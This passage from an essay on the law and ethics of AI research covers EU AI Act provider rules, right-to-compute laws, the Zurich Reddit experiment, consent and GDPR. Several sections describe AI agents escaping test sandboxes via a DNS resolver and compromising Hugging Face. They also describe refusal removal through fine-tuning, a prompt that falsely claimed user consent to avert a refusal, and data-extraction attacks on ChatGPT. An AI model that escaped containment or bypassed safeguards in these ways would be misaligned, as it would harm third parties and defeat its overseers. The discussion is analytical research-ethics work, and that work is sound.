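The act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and summarizing its training data. It doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under European Commission guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission usually considers a change significant if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

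A researcher often doesn't know how much computing power went into training the original model. If the researcher can't estimate it either, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* says the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

Few individuals will come close to either figure. A common estimate of the number of training operations is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. If the linguist trains the 21-billion-parameter gpt-oss on 10 million tokens, the estimate is 6 × (2.1 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁸, and the lower threshold is about 26,000 times that number.

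But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. Such fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the linguist's project, yet it could change a model's risk much more. The Commission's rule is a sensible way to decide who has to write documentation, since it is easy to apply and spares thousands of small projects, but it would be a bad way to decide which modified models are safe to publish.

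Even a very large modification doesn't make someone a provider if the result stays in the laboratory. The act defines a provider as someone who also places the model on the market or, for an AI system, puts it into service. Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model normally has duties only for the modification. The 2026 amendments did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

### Right-to-compute laws

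In April 2025 Montana became the first state to enact a "right to compute" law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government restriction on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so the law extends to a model on a laptop.

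A compelling interest must be "of the highest order" and impossible to achieve by less restrictive means. The act gives four examples, though others can qualify:

- requiring a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances from data centers

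The law binds only state and local government, so Meta can still enforce the Llama license in Montana and federal prosecutors can still bring charges. It also doesn't change intellectual-property law, and it protects only the "common or intended use" of computational resources. Running a chatbot is surely a common use, but a state lawyer could argue that removing its safeguards is neither common nor intended, and Montana's courts would have to decide.

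Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator from Billings, sponsored Montana's "Right to Compute" law. Schmauch's announcement for the state's Senate Republicans, *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*, presents the law as a defense of free speech and property, with the slogan "Computation is speech". The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills, has adopted a version for other states, and New Hampshire legislators have proposed a constitutional amendment with the same aim.

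People who want states to regulate AI have good reason to oppose such laws. A state that wanted to restrict a dangerous kind of model would have to show that nothing milder would work, possibly before the model had hurt anyone. The definition also covers infrastructure, so a law that appeals to hobbyists could be even more useful to a data-center company fighting a local ordinance. The Montana bill originally required a way to shut down AI that controls critical infrastructure, but the final version requires only a risk management policy.

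Montana's act benefits researchers mostly by protecting them against future laws. The rules most likely to stop a local experiment today are licenses, federal statutes and bans on particular outputs. The act changes no licenses or federal statutes, and probably few of the bans.

### Whether private experiments harm nobody

These laws are based on the idea that what people do on their own computers harms nobody else. This is true of many experiments, but only if the machine is isolated, nothing is released from it, and the researcher alone bears the risk.

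Local experiments must run on an isolated machine, because a researcher's own computer can still connect to other people's. In September 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased AI agent on an information-search task in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the agent reached a DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models until it could close the gap, and resumed on October 1.

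OpenAI had already tightened its controls in August, after a much worse incident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that models in the company's internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia or leaked ChatGPT users' private images. None of the people affected had agreed to take part in an experiment.

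OpenAI's agents were more capable than the models hobbyists can download, and in July there were thousands of them. A model that only writes text on an offline laptop can't do anything similar. An open-weight agent with a browser, a command line and access to the home network is much closer to OpenAI's case, because although the model is weaker, the person running it also has weaker controls. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds, and its strongest models continually test the containment.

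A home researcher can remove the network connection altogether, which is safer than trying to filter it. The machine should hold no passwords or private files, and the agent can work with locally stored copies of websites. If the experiment needs a live connection, the researcher should no longer treat it as private and should plan it as a test that can affect other people.

A modified model kept offline during an experiment may not stay private afterwards. Someone can upload it months later, or an automatic backup can copy it to a shared drive.

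Publishing a paper can also spread a capability, even if the researchers release no weights. After Arditi and colleagues published their finding about refusals, hobbyists used it to make and share versions of popular models that no longer refuse. The researchers still had good reasons to publish, because developers needed to know how easily their safeguards could fail, and people were already removing refusals by fine-tuning. But the researchers couldn't have justified publication by saying the experiment was private.

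The researcher does not bear the risk alone when an experiment uses somebody else's data or likeness. Suppose someone trains an offline model to imitate a former partner, using that person's messages, and never shows it to anyone. The household exception might make this lawful in the EU, but the former partner could still fairly complain that they wrote the messages for a person and not for a simulation. The experiment arguably harms them even if nothing leaks, and a stolen laptop would expose the messages.

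The linguist's work, by contrast, passes easily because the texts are published, the computer is offline and the model only translates. For work like this, the law should require no permission beyond the model's license and any permission needed to use the data. Running on a home computer is not enough to justify an online agent or a model trained on strangers' medical records.

### Publishing a modified model

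Most of the danger in modifying a model comes from giving it to others. If a researcher removes a model's refusals in order to measure its abilities, the modified model could help a criminal, but only if the criminal obtains it. Publishing the weights is a separate act and needs its own justification.

Publishing a model lets other researchers check the result on the same model instead of trying to rebuild it, and lets those without money for training build on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that companies with closed models often adopt techniques and safety practices developed on open ones. Outside evaluators also need a model known to be dangerous to check whether their tests work, and a published model without safeguards could serve as one.

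The first argument against publishing a model is that it is irreversible. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily and use them without oversight. Developers have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models specifically for harmful tasks. A researcher who publishes a model can't see who downloads it or fix a problem discovered later.

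Defenders of publication reply that determined people can remove the safeguards themselves. The evidence mostly supports them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best methods for making a model permanently forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. But removing safeguards takes some technical skill, and a ready-made model is available to people without it. How much publication matters depends on the modification. Another version of an old model that swears and tells crude jokes adds practically nothing to what anyone can already download. A model trained further on virology papers, or one with its removed knowledge of pathogens restored, could give people an ability they didn't have.

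The researcher should therefore compare what a stranger could do with the modified weights to what they could do with the original model and public instructions. If the difference is small, the benefits to research usually justify publication. If it is large and the subject is weapons or serious cyberattacks, the researcher should publish the results and as much of the method as is safe, but withhold the weights. This would still give the field much of what it needs. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of these risks depends on openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

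Publication also changes the researcher's legal position in Europe. Uploading a model for anyone to download, even free of charge, can count as placing it on the market if done in the course of a commercial activity. The exclusion for pre-market research then ends. The new EU ban could apply to a start-up that releases an image generator with its filters removed, if people can readily and repeatedly use it to make the forbidden images and it lacks adequate safeguards. A hobbyist with no commercial activity may fall outside the act, but national criminal law on such tools could still apply.

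A researcher can also share the weights only with people who apply and explain why they need them. Hugging Face lets uploaders approve each download. This suits a model without safeguards that other evaluators want to use to check their tests, but only if every recipient keeps the copy secure. For the most dangerous modifications, it is safer for evaluators to send their tests to the researcher, who runs them and returns the results.

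## Consent of the people an experiment touches

A researcher can have an AI company's authorization, a suitable license and a full safe harbor, and still lack permission from the people the experiment affects. A company can let someone test its chatbot, but it can't consent for a stranger whose mind the chatbot may try to change about abortion.

Informed consent means that a person agrees freely, knows what the research involves and can withdraw. The best-known American version is in the Common Rule, which covers research on people that federal agencies conduct or pay for. Under this rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), researchers must explain the study's purpose, length, procedures and foreseeable risks in language the person understands. They must also explain how far they will keep records confidential and tell the person that they can refuse or stop at any time without penalty.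 The person must have a real opportunity to ask questions and consider whether to take part.

Accepting terms of service meets very few of the requirements for informed consent. Few customers read the terms, nobody at the company will discuss them, and a customer who refuses can't use the product. The terms also don't describe any particular experiment. They often limit the company's liability, whereas the Common Rule prohibits consent forms from releasing researchers from liability for negligence.

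### Whom to ask

The people whose consent may be needed fall into three groups. Participants are the easiest to identify because the researcher recruits them. For example, the people who planned meals in NIST's field tests knew they were using an application for a study.

Users of a live product may not know that a study is going on. If a bank lets a researcher try two versions of its customer-service chatbot, its customers might get bad advice about a loan. The bank's permission covers only its computers, so the customers still have to decide for themselves whether to take part.

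An AI agent can also contact people who have no connection with the product. Suppose a researcher has an agent call 200 restaurants to test whether it can book a table. At five minutes a call, the staff would spend almost 17 hours on the experiment. The researcher could instead ask some restaurants in advance to accept test calls at an unspecified time, or hire people to play the staff.

Researchers also need a plan for accidental contact, such as when the UK AI Security Institute's agent targeted a volunteer software maintainer. Those who run such agents should limit whom the agents can reach, monitor the agents' messages and quickly tell anyone whom an agent has deceived.

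### The Zurich experiment

The Reddit forum r/changemyview invites people to post an opinion and hear arguments against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the commenter a "delta", which creates a public record of which arguments worked. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly posted AI-generated comments there, as Willison describes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. PC Gamer puts the number of comments at more than 1,700. The researchers said they used 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, though Willison writes of dozens.

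Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers also had a second AI system read the posting histories of the people they were answering. 404 Media reports that it guessed their age, race, gender, location and political beliefs, and that the team used these guesses to make the comments more persuasive. According to The Decoder, the team falsely told a model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". In the same sentence, the team told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy, so they were presumably trying to prevent a refusal.

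The team reported that its comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Personalized comments succeeded most often, at 18%, which implies a rate of about 3% for human commenters. In the team's draft, comments written without the personal details succeeded about 17% of the time. The profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, therefore seems to have added very little.

These figures are weak evidence about how persuasive AI is. According to *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, the study had no controls for other bots, trolls, deleted posts or the way the forum awards deltas. The results also don't separate the effect of the model's arguments from the effect of its invented life stories. A comment from a supposed rape survivor, for example, may persuade people because of who they think wrote it.

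A university ethics committee had reviewed the project. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the committee called the study "exceptionally" challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers followed neither recommendation. In a complaint quoted by Search Engine Journal, the forum's moderators say the committee had approved arguments based on values, and the team switched to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

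The researchers eventually told the moderators, who complained to the university and asked it to block publication. On April 26, 2025, after more than a month of exchanges with the team, the moderators told the forum's users. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers, who apologized for breaking the rules but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

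The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also said that the project had produced important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It added that it had no power to stop publication anyway. Reddit then announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish, though the university told Research Live that they did so "of their own accord". The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future studies. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo of concerns about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation.

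### Deception, missing consent and broken rules

Critics usually condemn the experiment as a whole, but the researchers did several things wrong, and correcting one would not have corrected the others.

The researchers hid which comments came from AI and invented a rape survivor as a supposed writer. Hiding the AI's role had a scientific purpose, since people might argue differently with a machine. Inventing the survivor had no such purpose, unless the team wanted to study false testimony. Everyone who read the discussion, including people who had survived rape, was also exposed to the lie.

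Even if every comment had been truthful, the researchers would still have experimented on people without consent. They chose whom to approach, tried to change those people's minds and measured the result. OpenAI also used r/changemyview to study persuasion, but worked from a downloaded copy of the forum. The posters hadn't agreed to that study either, but OpenAI didn't try to influence them.

Research that only observes public posts can still upset the people who wrote them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a team that retracted a paper after extensive complaints, and cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or something similar. People who post in public can expect strangers to read their posts, but they have much less reason to expect university researchers to argue with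 them through a fictional persona.

The team also broke the forum's ban on AI-generated comments and, according to a moderator, Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. Breaking these rules would have been wrong even if every poster had agreed to take part, because other readers and the volunteers who run the forum rely on them. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people. Moderators can waive their forum's rules, but they can't consent for its members.

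A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who ask first. The team could have asked to recruit volunteers for a study lasting several months, in which AI would write some replies and the researchers would not say which. A notice on each affected discussion could have warned other readers. The volunteers might have been more suspicious than usual, making the AI look less persuasive. That is a scientific drawback, but comparing the AI's replies with human comments to the same volunteers would still have been informative.

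### When ethics rules allow deception

Under the Common Rule, a review board can let researchers leave out some of the information they would normally have to give participants, or waive consent altogether. Complete openness can change how participants behave. For instance, people who know that a psychologist is testing whether they help a stranger may help more than usual.

Some low-risk studies of adults are exempt from most of the rule. According to Oregon State University, the exemption covers brief, harmless and painless activities, such as playing an online game, that the researcher has no reason to think will offend or embarrass people. If the study deceives people about its nature or purpose, they must have agreed beforehand that they might be deceived, and the Zurich team had no such agreement.

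That leaves the general waiver, which has five conditions. The Common Rule wouldn't bind a Swiss university unless the US federal government funded the work, but the conditions are useful for judging the experiment.

1. **The research involves no more than minimal risk.** This means, roughly, the risks of ordinary life. The university's view is defensible for most of the comments, because people on Reddit meet strangers who argue and lie every day, and someone checked each comment. It is much less convincing for a fake trauma counselor, since the researchers couldn't know who was reading or how vulnerable they were.
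2. **The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.** Labeling each AI comment would have spoiled the experiment. Recruiting volunteers who accepted some secrecy would not, and the team doesn't appear to have shown otherwise. The prospect that many people would refuse is a poor reason not to ask them.
3. **If the study uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably do without it in identifiable form.** The researchers could reply that the posts were public and the usernames mostly pseudonymous, so this condition may not apply. If it does, the team could have justified profiling only for the personalized comments, and only if it couldn't test personalization on volunteers.
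4. **The waiver does not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.** The profiling may have violated Swiss data protection law, in which case the experiment fails here. Without the waiver, people could also have refused to let a university infer their race and politics.
5. **Whenever appropriate, the researchers tell people afterward.** This was plainly appropriate, because people may have changed their opinions on the word of someone who didn't exist. The moderators told the forum and listed the accounts. There is no sign that the researchers contacted each person their bots had answered.

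A waiver has to meet every applicable condition. An American board should have refused this one for failing the second condition, and it probably failed the fourth too. The Common Rule also normally requires a board to approve changes before researchers make them, so the switch to personalized arguments would have been a separate violation.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Medical research has a far worse history, and nobody has documented a lasting injury from the Reddit comments. But Fiesler was right to reject the description "low risk", because calculating the risk to each participant leaves out the damage to a community's trust.

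### Experiments by companies

If a chatbot company had run the same experiment on its own customers, it might not have needed an ethics review. The Common Rule generally doesn't apply to research that a company funds with its own money, though some institutions and a few states apply similar rules more widely.

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, to see whether the users' posts would change. Their posts changed very slightly. Two researchers had worked on the project at Cornell, but the university's review board decided that it fell outside its program because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. The paper reporting the experiment argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. The journal later published an expression of concern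 that users had not given fully informed consent or had a chance to opt out.

AI companies constantly compare versions of their products, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to get every customer's consent for a change as small as a shorter greeting. But a company that wants to know whether a more affectionate chatbot makes lonely people talk to it for longer should recruit volunteers, because the experiment could affect participants' health and relationships. The same goes for experiments that try to change people's political opinions or financial decisions. Outside researchers who work with a company shouldn't avoid their university's review by having the company run the experiment.

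### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has its own consent rules for developers who test high-risk systems on the public. *Article 60* lets providers and prospective providers run these tests outside a regulatory sandbox, a testing program that a public authority supervises. High-risk uses include biometrics, education and employment (WilmerHale, *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act*, 2024).

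Suppose a software company wants to try a new résumé-screening tool on real job applicants before selling it. The company must first send a testing plan to the national authority that supervises AI products and get its approval. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. The test can normally last up to six months and can be extended once for six more.

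Article 61 then requires "freely-given informed consent" from the applicants before they take part. They must be told the purpose of the test, its duration, any inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for the tool's decision to be reversed or disregarded (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* reproduces the text). The company must record their consent and give them a copy. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can demand that the company delete their personal data. Law enforcement can test without consent when asking for it would prevent the test, but the test must then not harm the people involved.

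The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions. This is hard in hiring, because reversing a rejection does little good once somebody else has the job. The company could run the tool alongside the employer's usual process and compare the results without letting the tool reject anyone. Applicants who refuse to take part should still go through the usual process, because consent is hardly free if people fear that refusing will hurt their chances.

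Both articles appear to apply now, since the EU AI Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, and the July amendments don't seem to have postponed them. The articles may still be awkward to use, because the European Commission has to specify the details of the testing plan in separate rules. The amendments extended Article 60 to AI in some other regulated products. They also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, including vehicles and aircraft.

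These articles cover companies that test their own systems before release, so they do little to help independent evaluators. An outsider who wants to test a hiring tool already on the market can't get approval under Article 60 and doesn't need it.

### Fake applicants and real employers

An auditor suspects that an employer's AI hiring system rejects qualified women. The auditor plans to submit pairs of invented applications that are alike except for the applicant's sex, then compare the results. If the auditor asks first, the employer can correct the system just for the test or have a person check every decision.

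Researchers used this method long before AI. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Employers would probably not have behaved normally if they had known about the study.

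If only software reads the applications, the auditor may not be deceiving any individual. The employer is an organization, and its objection concerns authorization and contract rather than informed consent. Under the reasoning in *Sandvig*, creating the fake profiles would not by itself be a federal computer crime.

Once a recruiter reads the applications, the auditor is deceiving a person and should meet something like the Common Rule's conditions. A small audit usually can, because it takes only a few minutes of the recruiter's time, it uses no private information about a real applicant, and there is often no other way to see how the system treats outsiders. The recruiter has a right not to be humiliated, so the auditor should publish results for the employer or the system and leave individuals out. Neither the recruiter nor the employer has a right to keep unlawful discrimination secret.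 The auditor can explain the test to the employer before publishing the results.

Real applicants are easier to overlook. If the system sends the best ten of 200 applications to a recruiter, two strong fake ones could take the places of two people who need the job. The auditor should choose employers with many similar vacancies, send few applications to each, and withdraw them as soon as the system has ranked them. If the system fills its shortlist immediately and never reopens it, withdrawal comes too late, and the auditor should find another method, such as using a test account from the software's maker or working with a regulator that can demand records.

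This audit is easier to defend than the Zurich experiment, though both depend on lies. The auditor deceives an organization about a routine application to check whether it obeys the law. The Zurich team deceived private individuals about rape and racism to learn how to influence them, and it had a workable alternative. The audit would lose much of this advantage if the auditor invented a traumatic past to win a recruiter's sympathy.

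### Whether the AI system has to agree

A few people also ask whether researchers need consent from the AI system itself. No law in the United States, the EU or Britain requires it, and experts disagree about whether today's models have experiences that would make the question meaningful.

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a ban, effective November 12, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the rule is for extreme cases with no discernible purpose and exempts "model testing and research". A researcher who insults Claude a thousand times to see whether its answers get worse therefore does not break this rule. The rest of the policy still requires authorization for jailbreaking Claude.

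The main method of enforcement is Claude's ability to end a conversation, so the model could cut off a legitimate test by mistake. Anthropic introduced this ability in its consumer chat interfaces in 2025, so a researcher who uses the API may avoid the problem. Anthropic said in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) that it was "highly uncertain" about the moral status of Claude and other language models, but wanted to take precautions that took little effort.

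Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, thinks the precautions are a mistake. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argues that consciousness is very likely biological and that AI systems do not feel or suffer. He also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular. Because Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, he argues, Claude's expressions of uncertainty are not evidence of an inner life. He worries more about control, since a very capable system that believed it had rights might resist people who tried to restrict it. In an interview that TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) describes, he called efforts to protect model welfare "very dangerous".

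The circularity argument is strong, and it also applies to consent. A developer can train a model to agree to experiments or to refuse them, so a model's "yes" is little evidence that an experiment is acceptable. The argument is a reason to distrust the model's testimony, but it doesn't prove that the model has no experiences, and Suleyman concedes that the science of consciousness is unsettled.

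Researchers can reasonably experiment on a model without its consent while avoiding pointless cruelty, and avoiding it takes almost no effort. A stricter rule could do harm if it stopped people from testing how models behave under pressure, because the users who depend on those models can certainly suffer.

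## Privacy: personal data in tests, logs and model outputs

A volunteer in a chatbot experiment may type in private information about somebody else. Data protection law covers that person too, so researchers have to know whose information they hold as well as who agreed to take part.

Personal data can enter research through the inputs, for example when a hospital tests a chatbot on patients' notes. It can also be in the conversation logs researchers study, because people tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages. And it can come out of the model, which might repeat a phone number from its training data or invent a crime and attribute it to a real person.

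The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to a person who is or can be identified. The information doesn't have to be secret or true. The UK kept most of these rules after it left the EU. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but it has laws for particular fields such as health care, and many states have their own.

### When one person consents for two

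Suppose a woman gives researchers a chatbot conversation in which she pasted her brother's messages about his drinking and asked how to reply. She can agree to share her own questions, but her brother hasn't agreed to share his messages and probably doesn't know the conversation exists.

His drinking may count as health data, which EU law protects more strictly, and the researchers can't argue that it was already public. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed this in April 2026 in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*. The guidelines treat sensitive information as public only if the person it concerns clearly chose to publish it. A revealing photo that a friend or relative posted doesn't qualify.

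Real chat logs often contain other people's private information. In 2024 Natalie Grace Brigham and colleagues searched WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, and found journalists who had pasted in confidential correspondence with sources. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found identifying details in 48% of the translation requests they examined. These requests often involve a letter or document that somebody else wrote.

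The researchers don't necessarily need the brother's consent, because EU law offers other grounds for using his data. Without it, they need one of those grounds, and his sister can't supply it. The simplest solution is to ask her to delete his messages before she sends the conversation.

### The EU rules step by step

A European university wants to study 10,000 donated conversations to see how well a chatbot answers questions about alcohol. It first has to decide whether the conversations are personal data, since the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), the answer can depend on who holds the data. *Schrödinger's data* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, sets out the draft's three tests. Data is safely anonymous if no record singles out one person, nobody can link a record to other data about the same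 person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that fails any of these tests needs further analysis.

Removing the names from a conversation often doesn't make it anonymous. A message that mentions a divorce, a small village and an unusual job may describe only one person. According to LexBlog's *EDPB guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board expects AI to make re-identification quicker and cheaper, so a dataset that is anonymous today may not stay that way.

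If the data is personal, the university needs a lawful basis for using it. The volunteers can consent, but agreeing to take part in a study is legally separate from agreeing to the use of their data, and the form has to distinguish the two. A public university can often rely instead on a law that gives it the task of doing research. A company or charity would more likely rely on "legitimate interest", which requires it to name a lawful interest, show that no less intrusive method would serve it, and weigh it against the interests of the people whose data is used. The EDPB says that genuine research often carries significant weight in that comparison.

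Using personal data about health, religion, politics and some other subjects needs a further justification under Article 9 of the GDPR. For the brother's drinking, this would normally have to be a national or EU law on research. If there is no such law and the university can't ask him for consent, it should remove that part of the conversation.

Data minimisation also limits the university to the data it needs for its purpose. It does not need the volunteers' internet addresses or their conversations about holidays. If anonymous data would answer the question, the university must use that. Otherwise it should replace names with codes and store the key separately, a method called pseudonymisation. Pseudonymised data is still personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it back to a person.

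Article 89 of the GDPR requires suitable safeguards for research, such as a secure computer that nobody can download from, ethics review, or a contract that bans re-identification. With these in place, other parts of the GDPR normally let researchers reuse data collected for another purpose, and let them keep it for longer. Researchers can also refuse a deletion request if granting it would seriously impair the research. They still need a lawful basis for processing the data.

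These freedoms apply only to scientific research, and the board's draft lists six signs of it: a systematic method, ethical standards, verifiable results that the researchers share, independence and suitable qualifications, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and a prospect of doing so. Work that shows all six is presumed to qualify. One of the board's examples is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university and publishes the results. A shop that analyzes its sales to plan its marketing doesn't qualify, and a chatbot company that privately tests which greeting keeps customers talking probably wouldn't either.

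Artists and hobbyists without academic qualifications can point to proven experience, work under a qualified researcher, or explain why their project is scientific anyway. If they can't, they may still be able to use personal data under the ordinary rules.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. The proposed text, quoted in Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), covers any research that "can also support innovation". The research must add to knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to benefit society and follow ethical standards, but it may also serve a commercial interest.

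The proposal doesn't mention AI, and members of the European Parliament disagree about whether it should. Some want to confirm that training, testing and validating AI systems can count as research. Others, on the far left and far right, want to exclude developing, training or optimizing AI. An exclusion worded that way could affect an outsider who fine-tunes a model to find out whether it leaks personal data, though it might not affect one who only evaluates a finished model.

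The Omnibus is not yet law. The member states' governments have agreed on their position, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (October 21, 2026), but final negotiations can start only when Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The governments rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, so under their version the university's 10,000 conversations would be no easier to treat as anonymous than they are now.

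Research funders and privacy campaigners want different changes. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on November 27, asks for a definition of scientific research based on methods rather than expected usefulness. It also wants the definition to include attempts to reproduce earlier results, which would help evaluators because they often repeat other people's tests. The European privacy group noyb says in its article *AI* that the governments' text creates "massive loopholes for AI". Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already uses a broad definition, which covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, including commercial research.

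### Whether a model contains personal data

It may be possible to extract a person's address from a model's weights. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model does not store personal data, so keeping a copy is not "processing" under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) disagreed that December. It says that information can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that the test is whether somebody could obtain it by means they are reasonably likely to use.

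Some models are built to provide personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. The board says these can never count as anonymous. Regulators have to judge other models trained on personal data case by case. Such a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for everyone in the training data:

- that somebody could extract their personal data from the model itself
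- that somebody could get it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident

The assessment has to cover direct access to the model, so a filter on a chatbot's answers isn't enough. A model that anyone can download may need to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a company's staff can use.

I think the board has the better argument, because when a chatbot reveals someone's address, it makes no difference to that person that the address was stored as statistics. But the board's standard is very hard to meet. No test can try every query, and 300,000 prompts without a leak wouldn't show that the risk is insignificant for each of millions of people.

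Someone who runs a downloaded model may therefore be processing personal data without having collected any. The board expects organizations that deploy such a model to check whether its developer broke the law, by looking at where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The check can be brief if the risk is low, so the linguist with the offline translation model shouldn't need to investigate the developer's entire dataset.

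### What models have repeated

For a 2021 paper, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out 1,800 passages that the model seemed to have memorized, and confirmed 604 of them against the training data. Some contained private individuals' names, phone numbers and email addresses, which in some cases had appeared in only one training document.

Companies later trained their chatbots to behave like assistants, which made memorized text harder to find but did not remove it. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others found that an odd instruction could make ChatGPT abandon its usual style and produce passages from its training data. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained memorized personal information. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

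These percentages come from attacks designed to cause leaks, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would see one. They also describe old models. They do show that training a model to be polite doesn't reliably remove the data it has memorized.

### What to keep, delete and report

A researcher who gets a plausible name and phone number from a model doesn't know at first whether the model memorized or invented them. Calling the number would settle it but intrude on the person who answers. Nasr's team instead compared the outputs with about nine terabytes of web text on their own computers, without revealing what they had found to anyone else.

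The researcher should keep what another person needs to confirm the flaw: the prompt, the time, the model version and settings, the kind of information, and an excerpt with the identifying parts blacked out. Saving a digital fingerprint (a hash) of a phone number can still expose the number, because a computer can try every possible phone number until one matches. If the company needs the full text to find it in the training data, the researcher can send it once through a secure channel and then delete it, including any copies in backups.

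The report should go to the model's developer and, for an open-weight model, to the site that hosts it. It is usually better to let the company or a data protection authority contact the people affected, because contacting them means using their data again. An exception is when someone is in immediate danger, for example because a stalker could now find their hidden address.

An accidental leak of personal data is a reason to stop testing, but researchers studying memorization have to make the model leak data on purpose. Before they begin, they need a lawful basis, an ethics review and a limit on the number of samples. If their collection of leaked data then gets out, the university may have to tell the regulator within 72 hours.

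### Three ways to study real conversations

Researchers who study how people use chatbots need real conversations, and the main ways of collecting them differ greatly in what they reveal and to whom.

From April 2023 to May 2024, Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT through a website, without an account. Users had to accept a notice about the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirm their agreement. The resulting WildChat dataset contains a million conversations in 68 languages from about 200,000 IP addresses. Anyone can download it to check published results or run the same prompts on a new model. The sample isn't representative of ChatGPT's customers, since people who find a free chatbot on a site for AI developers are probably more technical than most.

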